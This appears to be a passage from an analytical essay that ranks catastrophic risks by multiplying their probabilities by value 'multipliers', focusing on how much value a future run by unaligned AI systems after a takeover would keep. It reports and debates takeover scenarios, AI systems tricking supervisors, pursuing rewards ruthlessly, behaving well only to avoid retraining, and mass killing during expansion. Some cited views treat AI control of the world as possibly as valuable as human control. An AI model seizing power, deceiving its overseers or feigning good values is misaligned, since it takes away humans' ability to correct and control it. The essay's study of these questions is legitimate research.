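Doubts about AI consciousness alone would bring q close to 0 only if consciousness were very unlikely. Barnett imagines a critic who gives unaligned AI systems a 70% chance of being conscious. All else equal, that would lower q only to 0.7. He adds that AI minds might need less matter and energy than human minds, so the conscious ones could produce more value from the same resources.

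An AI's own experiences may matter less than what it wants. In 2018 Paul Christiano warned that compassionate people might confuse the claim that we should care about an AI's welfare with the claim that we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do. Conscious systems could fill the universe with objects of no value, and Greaves noted that systems without feelings could create large numbers of happy beings.

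### Whether its goals would overlap with ours

Christiano thought people who trust AI successors tend to picture them as humanity's children, who would spread through space and make their own strange kind of art. He found it just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising something like profit. He thought neither analogy was accurate, and concluded that the answer depends on hard questions about AI and morality.

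He said that, if forced to guess, he would put the value of unaligned AI systems in their own right at about 25% of the expected value lost by building them. More thought could lower that figure to 0% or raise it above 90%. He was partly considering a fallback plan in which people who could not align an AI would choose which unaligned AI to build. A system that nobody chose could be worth less.

Christiano called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing and the aligned AI's future is the baseline, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor needs a q of at least 0.9. If others would use the space after an extinction and replace half the baseline value, the gamble is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and q must be at least 0.95.

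To show that at least some unaligned AI systems could pass this test, he described a plan he admitted was implausible. People would simulate evolution on a computer until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then give it control of the real world. Nobody would have designed its goals, but evolution would have shaped them, much as it shaped ours. If every civilisation did this, each would give up one world and gain another, which seems better than each risking extinction. To avoid rewarding selfish civilisations, the simulators would first test whether the simulated people would make the same trade. The argument supports a high q for an AI that resembles an evolved civilisation, but AI companies don't build their systems that way.

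Barnett bases his case on how companies build AI in practice. They train their systems largely on human writing, so even an unaligned system would probably share many human ideas about what matters. He doesn't think its desires need to be noble. He sees no more moral worth in a person's desire for a luxury watch than in an AI's desire for a paperclip, but fulfilling either could satisfy a conscious being.

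Barnett then argues that human control is not especially good by the standard of total utilitarianism, the view that the best future has the greatest total well-being. Few people are total utilitarians. Most would rather preserve wild habitats than reduce the suffering of the animals in them, and people breed vast numbers of farm animals for food. Birth rates are falling, and no government has proposed drastic measures to raise them. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on their own consumption. He therefore sees no strong reason to think that an aligned future would contain more well-being than an unaligned one, and tentatively treats the two as about equal, which implies a q of about 1.

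### Deliberate and accidental value

Greenblatt replied that almost all the value in the future would come from deliberate attempts to create it. A computer that runs a factory might have a few pleasant experiences as a by-product, but one designed to run extremely good lives could produce far more value. On this view, the value of the future depends mainly on how many resources go to people or AI systems with that purpose. Greenblatt expects some humans to think about their values for a very long time, with help from much smarter advisers, and to reach conclusions like his. He expects less agreement from AI systems, because training may give them complicated and slightly wrong values.

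A simple model assumes that humans would devote 10% of their resources to creating good lives, and that all other resources produce 1 unit of value per unit as a by-product. The table shows how q varies with the share AI systems would devote to creating good lives and with how much more value deliberate effort produces. All the inputs are invented.

| Value of deliberate effort, compared with by-products | q if the AI devotes 10% | q if the AI devotes 1% | q if the AI devotes nothing |
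|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times as much | 1 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 100 times as much | 1 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

In the last row, for example, the human future is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 = 10.9, and the future of an AI that devotes 1% is worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 = 1.99.

The human share could also grow through trade. Greenblatt imagines that 10% of people want computing power to create good lives, while the other 90% compete for status by buying land on Earth or the most attractive stars. The 10% could then buy most of the computing power cheaply. An AI's share would have to grow just as much to keep q the same.

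Barnett replied that happiness is worth the same whether someone creates it for themselves or for others, so an AI that gave itself intensely good experiences for selfish reasons would be producing optimised value. Greenblatt accepted that such experiences count, but expected selfish beings to create far fewer minds than beings who set out to fill the universe with good lives. Barnett thought population size might favour the AI systems, because a small, rich human population could contain less total well-being than a huge population of poorer AIs.

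The model supports Greenblatt only if humans would devote a much larger share to creating good lives than the AI would. Shah defended that assumption with a simplified example. Suppose there are a million sets of values that someone with human moral concepts could hold. Humans hold a thousand of them, including utilitarianism, and give each equal weight, so utilitarianism gets 1/1,000. If an AI's values are drawn at random from the million, its expected weight on utilitarianism is 1/1,000,000. If nothing else creates value, q is 0.001.

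This result comes from treating the AI's values as random. If the AI instead put half its weight on the thousand values that humans hold, in the same proportions as humans do, q would be about 0.5. So q depends more on how much of human values an AI would absorb from training than on how many other values are possible.

Barnett objected that Shah's argument would also count against the next human generation, whose values are unknown too. Utilitarianism had little cultural influence 500 years ago, so it might not last even among humans. Shah agreed that he would dislike a future generation that prized war and slavery, but he shares much more background with future humans than with AI systems and expects future humans' values to be closer to his.

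### Aliens, AI systems and seven kinds of future

Greenblatt estimates that a future controlled by aliens would have 50–90% of the value of one controlled by humans, and that a future controlled by AI systems that had taken over would have 10–30%. He thinks aliens would be in roughly the same position as humans, so he would accept trading places with them. He also gives less weight to the parts of his own values that depend on accidents of human evolution. His main worry about aliens is that some would be sadistic or lack empathy.

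Barnett called it bizarre to prefer aliens to AI systems, because AI systems learn from human data and aliens don't. He compared this to preferring aliens to humanity's genetically engineered descendants. Greenblatt replied that developers might train an AI for the equivalent of millions of years on low-quality text and then select it for its results. That selection could favour systems that trick their supervisors and pursue rewards ruthlessly. He considered this scenario somewhat worse than the typical one he expected.

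Soares also expects aliens to do better than unaligned AI systems. Evolution keeps whatever survives and reproduces, which in humans led to families, friendship and concern for others. AI training favours whatever performs well on the tasks that developers choose, so he expects its by-products to have less in common with human values. He ranked four futures and guessed that each is worth less than the one before by a large factor: humans with aligned superintelligence, humans without it, aliens, and unaligned AI. If each drop were tenfold, the unaligned AI future would be worth a thousandth of the best one.

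Bensinger asked Soares to divide his probability among seven kinds of outcome. A strong utopia achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value. The next four are a weak utopia, a "pretty good" outcome and two "meh" outcomes, one with conscious beings and one with few or none. A weak dystopia is worse than an empty universe, and a strong dystopia is the kind of future that something trying to defeat human values would produce.

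If AI is misaligned, Soares gave about a 90% chance of a universe that largely lacks conscious experience and a 10% chance of one that is good on balance. Even if every future in that 10% were as good as the baseline, q would be only 0.1. He was practically certain that a superintelligence successfully aimed at what humans would ideally want would lead to a strong utopia. Bensinger noted that this is true almost by definition, because such an AI has already solved the problem of choosing the right goals.

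Soares also considered a world in which humans could never build superintelligence. He gave a 50% probability that aliens would eventually take over, 30% that a misaligned AI built by aliens would, and 20% that humans would stay in control. His probabilities for the outcomes come to about 3% for a strong utopia, 15% for a weak one, 21% for "pretty good", 15% for a "meh" outcome with consciousness, 42% for one without it and 3% for a weak dystopia. If misaligned AI systems built by aliens are as bad as those built by humans, they account for about 27 of the 42 percentage points for a universe without consciousness. He described all these figures as rough and unstable.

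### Whether it would cause suffering

An AI could cause suffering without wanting to. Pain guides animals' behaviour, and it may have evolved because it is a simple way to do so. An AI that needed many workers might give them something like pain for the same reason. Humans developed empathy partly because they depended on one another, whereas an AI without rivals would gain nothing from caring how its workers felt.

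The scale of this danger depends on what it takes to suffer. An indifferent AI could create enormous numbers of suffering minds by accident if simple programs can suffer, but such minds would be rarer if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness. A reader of Barnett's post suggested that very intelligent workers might not need pain, because they could foresee the consequences of their mistakes, but that fear and stress might still be useful to them.

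Deliberate cruelty seems less likely. Soares gave a strong dystopia almost no probability. He expects the worst outcomes, like the best, to come from conscious aliens, who are more likely than AI systems to care about the things humans care about. An AI with no interest in feelings has no reason to cause misery for its own sake. Partial success in alignment could be worse than complete failure, because an AI that wanted the human species to survive but did not care about its happiness might keep people alive in terrible conditions forever.

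Even a small chance of extreme suffering can greatly change q. Suppose a future run by AI systems has a 70% chance of being worthless, a 25% chance of being as good as the baseline and a 5% chance of being twice as bad as the baseline is good. Then q = 0.25 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.15. If the bad case were instead 20 times as bad as the baseline is good, q would be −0.75 and the multiplier would be 1.75.

### What a takeover reveals about the AI

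The multiplier depends on the average value of the AI systems that would seize power, which may differ greatly from the average for all AI systems. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this distinction for both AI systems and humans. He says today's AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, while developers reward their models for being helpful and kind, and can watch them much more closely than society watches a person. He therefore expects an average future AI to meet human moral standards better than an average human.

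A takeover would suggest that something had gone wrong. Davidson is much less certain about the values of future AI systems than about those of humans, so evidence of bad values should lower his opinion of an AI more than his opinion of a human. Suppose 80% of AI systems would create futures worth 0.9 and the rest futures worth 0, while 80% of humans would create futures worth 0.6 and the rest futures worth 0.3. The average is then 0.72 for AI systems and 0.54 for humans. But if only the worst fifth of each group seizes power, the future is worth 0 after an AI takeover and 0.3 after a human one.

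Davidson qualifies this argument. Whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it accepts human oversight and respects the law, and only partly on what it would do with the world. Developers might succeed in giving an AI good goals but fail to make it unwilling to pursue them by force. A takeover is therefore strong evidence that they failed to make it unwilling to use force, but weaker evidence about whether its goals are good.

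The table shows how much this matters, assuming an 80% chance that training produces good goals, leading to a future worth 0.8, and a 20% chance that it produces goals with no value. These numbers are also invented.

| Chance of a takeover with good goals | Chance of a takeover with worthless goals | Chance that the goals are good, given a takeover | q | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
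| 2% | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 0 | 1 |

Greenblatt's 10–30% already takes this evidence into account. He defined a takeover as a coup or revolution by AI systems, which would almost always go against their creators' intentions. Barnett thought a takeover would be weaker evidence about the systems' goals, partly because the word is so vague. If it includes a gradual and lawful shift of power to AI systems, it is little evidence of what their goals are. A ranking should therefore use the same definition of a takeover for both its probability and its multiplier.

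Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than one by a person or small group, although he gives no figures. People who seize power are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and some are vengeful or sadistic. Humans are also more likely than AIs to make disastrous mistakes when handling threats or dangerous technologies, though a dictator who followed an AI's advice could avoid them. But some people behave badly mainly to get ahead, and might behave better once they had absolute power and unlimited wealth.

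Davidson also doubts that today's models are a reliable guide to future ones. Developers are running out of internet text, so future systems may learn mostly by completing tasks in simulated environments with automatic scoring. Such training rewards productivity and persistence more than kindness. Systems that provide care or education might still get a lot of training in kindness, while those that do research or run factories might get little. He thinks such systems could waste large parts of the future but would still create a lot of value by human standards.

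Barnett likewise guesses that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, is already more utilitarian than the average person. Such evidence comes from models that humans supervise and can retrain. It supports a high q only if a system that had escaped supervision would act on the same values. A system that behaved well only to avoid retraining would give the same answers as one that held those values. Shah added that being inhumanly kind would itself make a model different from humans.

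### Which human future to compare it with

Because q is a ratio, it also depends on how well humans would use the future. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes the chance of avoiding a nearly worthless future from the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, and questions the assumption that survival would probably lead to a nearly ideal future. If an AI would achieve 5% of the best possible value, q is about 0.05 if humans would achieve nearly all of it, 0.25 if they would achieve 20%, and 1 if they would also achieve 5%.

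The case for human control does not require today's values to be good. Christiano argued that aligned AI keeps humanity's options open, since people could think for longer and still decide to hand the universe to some other kind of mind. If people would choose well, the baseline should be at least as good as a future run by AI systems, and q should not exceed 1. Barnett thinks this assumes without justification that humans would choose better than AI systems.

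Other writers expect most of the baseline's value to come from a small chance of an exceptionally good future. *P utopia is more important than p doom*, a forum post, calculates that a future run on normal human values adds almost nothing to expected value compared with a utopia. On that view, an AI takeover is bad mainly because it ends humanity's chance of reaching utopia, and q is low unless the AI might create one itself.

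AI systems might also run much of the baseline future with human approval. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that humans should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that revise their values by reflecting on moral questions, once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. If this went well, it would raise the value of the baseline but not the value of a takeover by systems that had failed those tests, so q for a takeover would fall.

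The value of q implied by Barnett's own numbers depends on when the AI is built. He valued aligned AI at 100% if built immediately and 50% if built in 100 years, and unaligned AI at 15% if built immediately and 25% if built in 100 years. This gives q = 0.15 for AI built immediately and 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5 for AI built in 100 years. These numbers include his concern for people alive today and for present communities and values, so they don't contradict his estimate of about 1 on total utilitarian grounds. He said he had not thought much about the exact figures.

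Greenblatt's figures reduce the gap in importance between takeover and extinction. The midpoints of his ranges for the value of a future relative to one run by humans are 0.2 for AI systems and 0.7 for aliens. The multiplier for a takeover is therefore 1 − 0.2 = 0.80. If aliens would use 64% of the space humanity left unused, as in Finnveden's model, the multiplier for extinction is 1 − 0.64 × 0.7 = 0.55. A takeover is then about 1.5 times as important as an equally likely extinction, compared with 2.8 times if aliens are as valuable as humans and the AI's future is worthless.

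The final table assumes that the AI systems would get all of the baseline's time and resources.

| Position | Implied q | m for AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Prevailing approach, as described by MacAskill | about 0 | about 1 |
| Soares | at most 0.10, probably much less | at least 0.90 |
| Greenblatt | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| Christiano's guess | 0.25, but possibly 0 or above 0.90 | 0.75, but possibly 1 or below 0.10 |
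| Christiano's "good successor" | at least 0.90 | at most 0.10 |
| Barnett's own values, AI built immediately | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Barnett's own values, AI built in 100 years | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Barnett, total utilitarian view | about 1, possibly higher or lower | about 0, possibly negative |
| Davidson | no figure, but probably higher than for a human takeover | probably lower than for a human takeover |

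## How moral views change the multipliers

Matthew Barnett's figures for the quality ratio of an AI takeover depend on which values he applies, so the ratio is partly a moral judgement. The duration share is also partly a moral judgement, because someone has to decide whose years count.

The example of three invented risks (a pandemic, an AI takeover and a permanent tyranny) assumed a total view, on which the value of the future is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. Other moral views change the multipliers and can reverse the ranking.

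### Counting only people now alive

Many people care about harm to those who exist but don't think it matters much whether future generations come into existence. A simple version of this view counts only people alive today. The baseline is then the value of the rest of their lives. Later species and aliens replace none of it, because their welfare doesn't count. The multiplier is roughly

m = share killed + share surviving × fraction of remaining value each survivor loses

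A pandemic that kills everyone has a multiplier of 1. The multiplier for an AI takeover depends on how many people the AI systems would kill. Ryan Greenblatt guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that about half of all living people would die in expectation, including the 25% chance he assigns to human extinction.

Greenblatt expects the largest danger to come from industrial expansion. AI systems that didn't care about people might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually use. Even a slight motive to spare people could therefore be enough, such as caring a little about humans or trading with aliens who do. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85%, and the chance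 that it would not be enough at about 20%. It might not be enough if, for example, rival AI systems were racing one another and couldn't coordinate.

After some adjustments, he estimates that the expansion has a 15% chance of causing extinction and would kill about 30% of people in expectation. The fight for control could also kill many people, especially if the AI systems were too weak to win without mass killing. A few systems might want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, which he counts as death. If humanity avoids extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share killed is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51.

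A commenter gave no more than a 10–15% chance that the AI systems would care even slightly. If everyone dies when they don't care, the expected death toll is at least 85%. Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about the toll shouldn't change most people's actions much, and notes that a takeover would probably make the long-term future much worse even if people survived. But on a view that counts only present people, raising the toll from 25% to 90% makes a takeover 3.6 times as important if survivors lose nothing.

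In the table, a takeover is assumed to kill half of all people and halve the value of the survivors' remaining lives, so m = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The tyranny is assumed to kill nobody but halve the value of everyone's remaining life. All three catastrophes are assumed to happen soon.

| | Probability | m, total view | Score | m, present people only | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic extinction | 4% | 0.64 | 0.0256 | 1.00 | 0.0400 |
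| AI takeover | 3% | 0.90 | 0.0270 | 0.75 | 0.0225 |
| Permanent tyranny | 2% | 1.50 | 0.0300 | 0.50 | 0.0100 |

The ranking is reversed. Most of the tyranny's victims have not been born yet, so they no longer count.

This view also gives much more importance to catastrophes from which humanity would recover. Toby Ord puts the chance that nuclear war ends or ruins humanity's future at 0.1% over a century, but the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, assume that such a war would kill at least 5 billion people. In a world of 9 billion, its multiplier is then at least 5/9 and its score at least 2.8%. An engineered pandemic that kills everyone has a similar score of 3%, if we use Ord's 3% estimate for its probability. If we instead gave both risks a multiplier of 1 and used Ord's probabilities of existential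 catastrophe, the pandemic would score 30 times as high as nuclear war.

A century is too long a period for this view, because few people alive today will be alive near the end of it. Shulman and Thornley therefore look at the next decade. Using Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate that the average US citizen has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

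### Giving more weight to suffering

Suffering-focused views give more moral weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* gives the example of an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. On a total view that gives each being equal weight, the loss is one part in 10 billion, but on a strongly suffering-focused view, the event could be among the worst things that ever happen.

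These views can also make the baseline negative, and the usual formula then gives the multiplier the wrong sign. A more general version is

m = (baseline value − value after the catastrophe) / size of the baseline value

where the size ignores any minus sign. A positive multiplier is still a loss, and a negative one an improvement.

To apply this to the three risks, suppose the baseline future contains 30 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. With the same time and resources, the later species would create 28 units of happiness and 12 of suffering, the AI systems 6 and 4, and the tyranny 10 and 20. If happiness and suffering have equal weight, these numbers give the original quality ratios of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.5. The table shows how the multipliers change when suffering has more weight. The first row is an extinction that leaves no successor.

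| | Equal weight | Suffering counts double | Suffering counts fourfold | Only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, no successor | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Pandemic, possible later species | 0.64 | 0.82 | −0.10 | −0.46 |
| AI takeover | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Permanent tyranny | 1.50 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 |

For example, if suffering counts fourfold, the baseline is worth 30 − 4 × 10 = −10 and the tyranny is worth 10 − 4 × 20 = −70. The loss is 60, or six times the size of the baseline. If suffering counts threefold, the baseline is worth 0 and the multiplier is undefined, so the losses have to be compared directly. Multipliers in different columns are not comparable because they have different baselines.

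The tyranny has the largest multiplier in every column. The AI takeover looks like an improvement in the last column only because these AI systems create little suffering. If they created 40 units instead of 4, the takeover's multiplier would be 3.00, three times the tyranny's.

A negative multiplier for extinction is not a reason to cause it. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, urges people who want to reduce suffering to cooperate with those who want humanity to settle space, accepting settlement in return for stronger safeguards against suffering. Trying to stop settlement would probably fail, and would turn potential allies into opponents.

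### Whether humanity's survival is good on balance

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that efforts to prevent extinction have positive expected value on most views that judge outcomes by their effects on welfare. They first extrapolated from today's world, with humans and animals spreading into space. Their model's result was positive when they weighted each animal's welfare by its neuron count, and negative when they used the square root of that count, which gives small animals such as insects more weight. They concluded that extrapolation doesn't settle the question.

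Their main argument is that powerful future beings may share the values we would hold after careful reflection, or care about something else entirely, but are unlikely to want the exact opposite. A machine that maximizes paperclips, for example, does not specifically aim to prevent happy lives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect far more deliberate effort to go into creating happiness than into creating suffering, and think the resulting happiness could plausibly outweigh any suffering that arises as a side effect.

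They give little weight to the argument that humanity should survive so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space. Descendants good enough to refrain for moral reasons would probably have achieved a fairly good outcome by settling it, and cruel or indifferent ones would not refrain. In their overall conclusion, they also count benefits of the work to reduce extinction risk that a multiplier for extinction leaves out, such as better international cooperation.

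Surviving humans might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess there is a 20% chance that the universe is already full of beings or things that matter morally. They assume that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on reducing existing suffering. They also assume that altruistic effort exceeds malicious effort by 40 to 1. On these figures, humanity would relieve suffering with about 5% of the resources in question and create it with 2.5%, so its survival would reduce suffering overall.

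A critic thought that 10 to 1 was the highest reasonable ratio. At that ratio, humanity would relieve suffering with 4.5% of the resources and create it with 10%. The break-even ratio is 21 to 1, and nobody has evidence that could show whether the true ratio is higher or lower.

The critic also questioned whether happiness can always make up for suffering. On some views, no number of happy lives compensates for extreme agony, so a future with far more happiness than suffering could still be bad. Good futures may also be harder to create than bad ones, because a good life might need freedom, friendship and knowledge as well as pleasure, whereas intense pain is bad on its own.

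### Who would settle space instead

Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that if extinction would leave space to a worse civilisation, even a pessimist about humanity may prefer human survival. Suppose a human future is worth −10 and an alien one −15. If aliens would never come, preventing extinction makes things worse by 10. If there is a 50% chance that they would, extinction has an expected value of −7.5, and preventing it makes things worse by only 2.5. If the chance is above two thirds, preventing extinction makes things better. The critic accepted this reasoning but doubted that anyone knows enough about aliens to say they would be so much worse.

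Tomasik puts the chance that human settlement of space would increase total suffering at about 70%, before considering any compromise with other people. Settlers might spread wild animals to other planets, and most of those animals would die young and painfully. Settlers might also run simulations containing minds that suffer. Missions to relieve suffering on alien planets could reduce the total, but Tomasik doubts that people would support them, and nobody has found alien life.

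He considers it plausible that humans are more compassionate than the average alien civilisation, because humans seem more empathetic than most animals. But minds created by humans would probably be more like ours, and so more likely to feel what we recognise as suffering.

To see how much human compassion could matter, Tomasik supposes that settlement guided by human values is worth −0.5 and settlement by aliens −1. If P is the probability that aliens would settle the region in humanity's absence, human settlement is better when

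−0.5 > −1 × P

which requires P to be above 0.5. But compassionate humans might lose control to a rogue AI or to competitive pressure. If there is a 50% chance of this, and the result is as bad as alien settlement, settlement from Earth is worth 0.5 × −1 + 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.75. P must then be above 0.75.

When he wrote this, Tomasik found it hard to justify a probability above 75%. The later estimates of the share of humanity's space that aliens would take are 64% in Lukas Finnveden's model and 84% in Maxime Riché's reading of Tristan Cook's model. In the second calculation, setting P to 64% makes extinction the less bad outcome, while setting it to 84% makes human settlement less bad. The sign of a suffering-focused multiplier can therefore depend on the same disputed anthropic assumptions as the estimated number of aliens.

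### If futures are either nearly worthless or nearly ideal

Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this rule depends on a claim it calls Dichotomy. The claim is that, whatever people do, the future will almost certainly be either nearly worthless or extremely good.

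If Dichotomy is true, every outcome has a multiplier close to 0 or 1. A catastrophe that could lead to either kind of outcome has an average multiplier in between, but we can adjust its probability instead, by counting only the outcomes with a multiplier near 1 as existential catastrophes. Suppose a pandemic has a 4% chance of killing everyone and, if it does, there is a 50% chance that a later species creates a nearly ideal future. Its multiplier is about 0.5. We could also describe the pandemic as having a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe with a multiplier of about 1. Ranking risks by the probability of existential catastrophe would then give nearly the same order as ranking them by expected value.

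Forethought gives an example of how Maxipok can fail if Dichotomy is false. In its example, terrorists with bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but make society permanently more authoritarian, reducing the value of the future by 5%. Maxipok favours the government. But if a future with neither extinction nor the government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. The government's damage has a multiplier of only 0.05, but it is certain, so it matters more than a 1% risk of losing everything.

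One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually discover what is best and do it. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid arguments that could change his mind. Another argument is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times as valuable as almost any other likely use, so any future not devoted to it would be nearly worthless by comparison. The evidence for this is thin. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That might suggest that a few experiences are far better than the rest, but we can't infer much from it about what minds in the distant future could feel.

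Even if the best use of resources is vastly better than the others, different groups could control different parts of space and use them differently. If groups that put their resources to the best use hold 40% of them and everyone else creates almost nothing of value, the future is worth 40% of the ideal. An event that permanently cut their share to 30% would destroy a quarter of the baseline value, so its multiplier would be 0.25. Forethought thinks such divisions could last, because the distance between stars would make each group's territory easy to defend.

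A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the argument, pointed out that having a very large number of groups might support Dichotomy instead. The good and bad territories would average out, so most futures in which humanity survived would have a similar value. But they would average out only if the groups' values were largely independent. If the groups all inherited the same laws or were advised by similar AI systems, changing those laws or systems would change the average.

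Another commenter defended a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most events that permanently move civilisation away from the best outcomes might leave it with less than 10% of the value it would otherwise have had. Those events would then have multipliers above 0.9, and ranking risks by probability would still be a good, though not reliable, rule of thumb.

Uncertainty about Dichotomy also weakens its effect on the multipliers. Suppose someone gives Dichotomy a 50% probability and thinks a mediocre future would be worth 2% of the baseline if it is true and 60% if it is false. If the baseline has the same value in both cases, the mediocre future is worth 31% of the baseline on average, and a catastrophe that leads to it has a multiplier of 0.69.

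The result changes if the best futures are far more valuable when Dichotomy is true. If the baseline is worth 100 in that case and 1 otherwise, its average value is 50.5. The mediocre future is worth 2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, for an average of 1.3. The multiplier is then 0.97, and Dichotomy is almost true in expectation. Forethought objects that the same reasoning would give even more influence to unlikely theories with still higher stakes, unless their probability fell as fast as the stakes rose.

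### When value levels off

The claim that nearly all surviving futures are close to ideal is more plausible if extra resources add less and less value. Forethought describes a future in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and happy lives without war or environmental destruction. By common-sense standards, this seems close enough to ideal that nobody should give it up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. On a total view, the gamble would be worth taking if the better future were more than a thousand times as large.

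A simple value function that levels off is

V = w / (w + k)

where w is the total welfare humanity or a successor creates, as a multiple of the baseline, and k is the amount of welfare at which V reaches half of its upper limit. The smaller k is, the sooner value levels off.

For the AI takeover, w is 0.1. With k = 0.1, the baseline is worth 1 / 1.1 = 0.909 and the AI's future is worth 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. The AI systems therefore replace 55% of the value while creating only 10% of the welfare, and the multiplier is 0.45. The pandemic has a 50% chance of leaving no successor and a 50% chance of leaving one with w = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so we average over the two cases.

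The tyranny's total welfare is negative. Intuitively, making such a world ten times as large makes it about ten times as bad, so the table uses a straight line for value below zero, with the same slope as the curve has at zero.

| | Total view | k = 1 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic extinction | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| AI takeover | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Permanent tyranny | 1.50 | 2.00 | 6.50 | 51.50 |

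An AI takeover would lose little value if k were small enough, because even an AI that used most of its resources badly would come close to the upper limit. The pandemic's multiplier can't fall below 0.50, because half the time no successor appears. With probabilities of 4% and 3%, the pandemic moves above the takeover in the ranking when k is 0.1.

The tyranny's multiplier grows because good futures are limited in value while bad ones are not. This asymmetry can even make the expected value of humanity's survival negative. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If a good civilisation around one star already came close to the upper limit, a future that filled all of them with suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. A chance of slightly more than 1 in 10²² of such a future would then be enough to make survival bad in expectation.

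All these changes depend on applying the limit only to the welfare that humanity or its successor creates. If the limit applies to welfare in the whole universe, the multipliers are almost the same as under the total view. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain that humanity's contribution is probably tiny compared with that of the rest of the universe, and that a small enough section of a curve is almost straight. For example, if the rest of the universe contains 1,000 times the baseline welfare, the multipliers are again 0.64, 0.90 and 1.50, even with k at 0.01.

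## How the ranking changes when the numbers change

A different moral view can reverse the ranking of the three invented risks. Even on the total view, a much smaller change can swap two of them, because the AI takeover scores 0.0270 and the pandemic 0.0256, a lead of only about 5%.

### Break-even values

A break-even value is the value of an input at which two risks have equal scores. To find one, set the scores equal and solve for that input while holding the others fixed. The pandemic has a multiplier of 0.64, so it catches up with the takeover when

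probability × 0.64 = 0.0270

which gives a probability of 4.22%. The table does the same for the other inputs that could close the gap.

| Input | Current value | Break-even value | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the pandemic | 4% | 4.22% | +5.5% |
| Probability of the takeover | 3% | 2.84% | −5.2% |
| Chance of a later species (r) | 0.5 | 0.45 | −9.7% |
| Later species' duration share (d) | 0.9 | 0.81 | −9.7% |
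| Later species' quality ratio (q) | 0.8 | 0.72 | −9.7% |
| AI systems' quality ratio (q) | 0.1 | 0.147 | +47% |

Nobody can estimate to within 10% the chance that intelligence would evolve again, so these two risks are practically tied. The tyranny's lead is a little more secure, lasting until its probability falls from 2% to 1.8% or its quality ratio rises from −0.5 to −0.35.

Changing one input at a time makes a ranking look more stable than it is. A simultaneous drop of about 3.4% in each of r, d and q for the later species would be enough to put the pandemic ahead of the takeover.

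Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues varied several inputs together in *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*. They compared two uses of money rather than two risks: preparing for a catastrophe that disables electricity and industry, and research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every human task at least as well as people. AGI safety became the better use only when they moved four inputs to the pessimistic 5th percentile at once in one version of their model, and seven in the other. They concluded that the case for spending a significant amount on preparation now was "quite robust".

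If the inputs were independent, the chance of four of them all being that unfavourable would be about 6 in a million. Smaller shifts in more inputs could also reverse the ranking, so this isn't the chance that the ranking is wrong. The inputs may not be independent either, because someone who is too optimistic about one may be too optimistic about the rest. Denkenberger and colleagues were only 50–88% confident that spending the whole $40 million or so on preparation would beat spending it on AGI safety.

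### When a lead in probability is safe

The invented probabilities are close together, but many published ones are not. Toby Ord, for instance, estimates the risk at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. If, for illustration, we take these as the chances of a takeover and of a pandemic that kills everyone, and keep the pandemic's multiplier at 0.64, the pandemic scores 0.0213. The takeover scores less than the pandemic only if its multiplier is below 0.213, which requires a quality ratio above 0.79, whereas a ratio of 0.147 was enough in the invented example.

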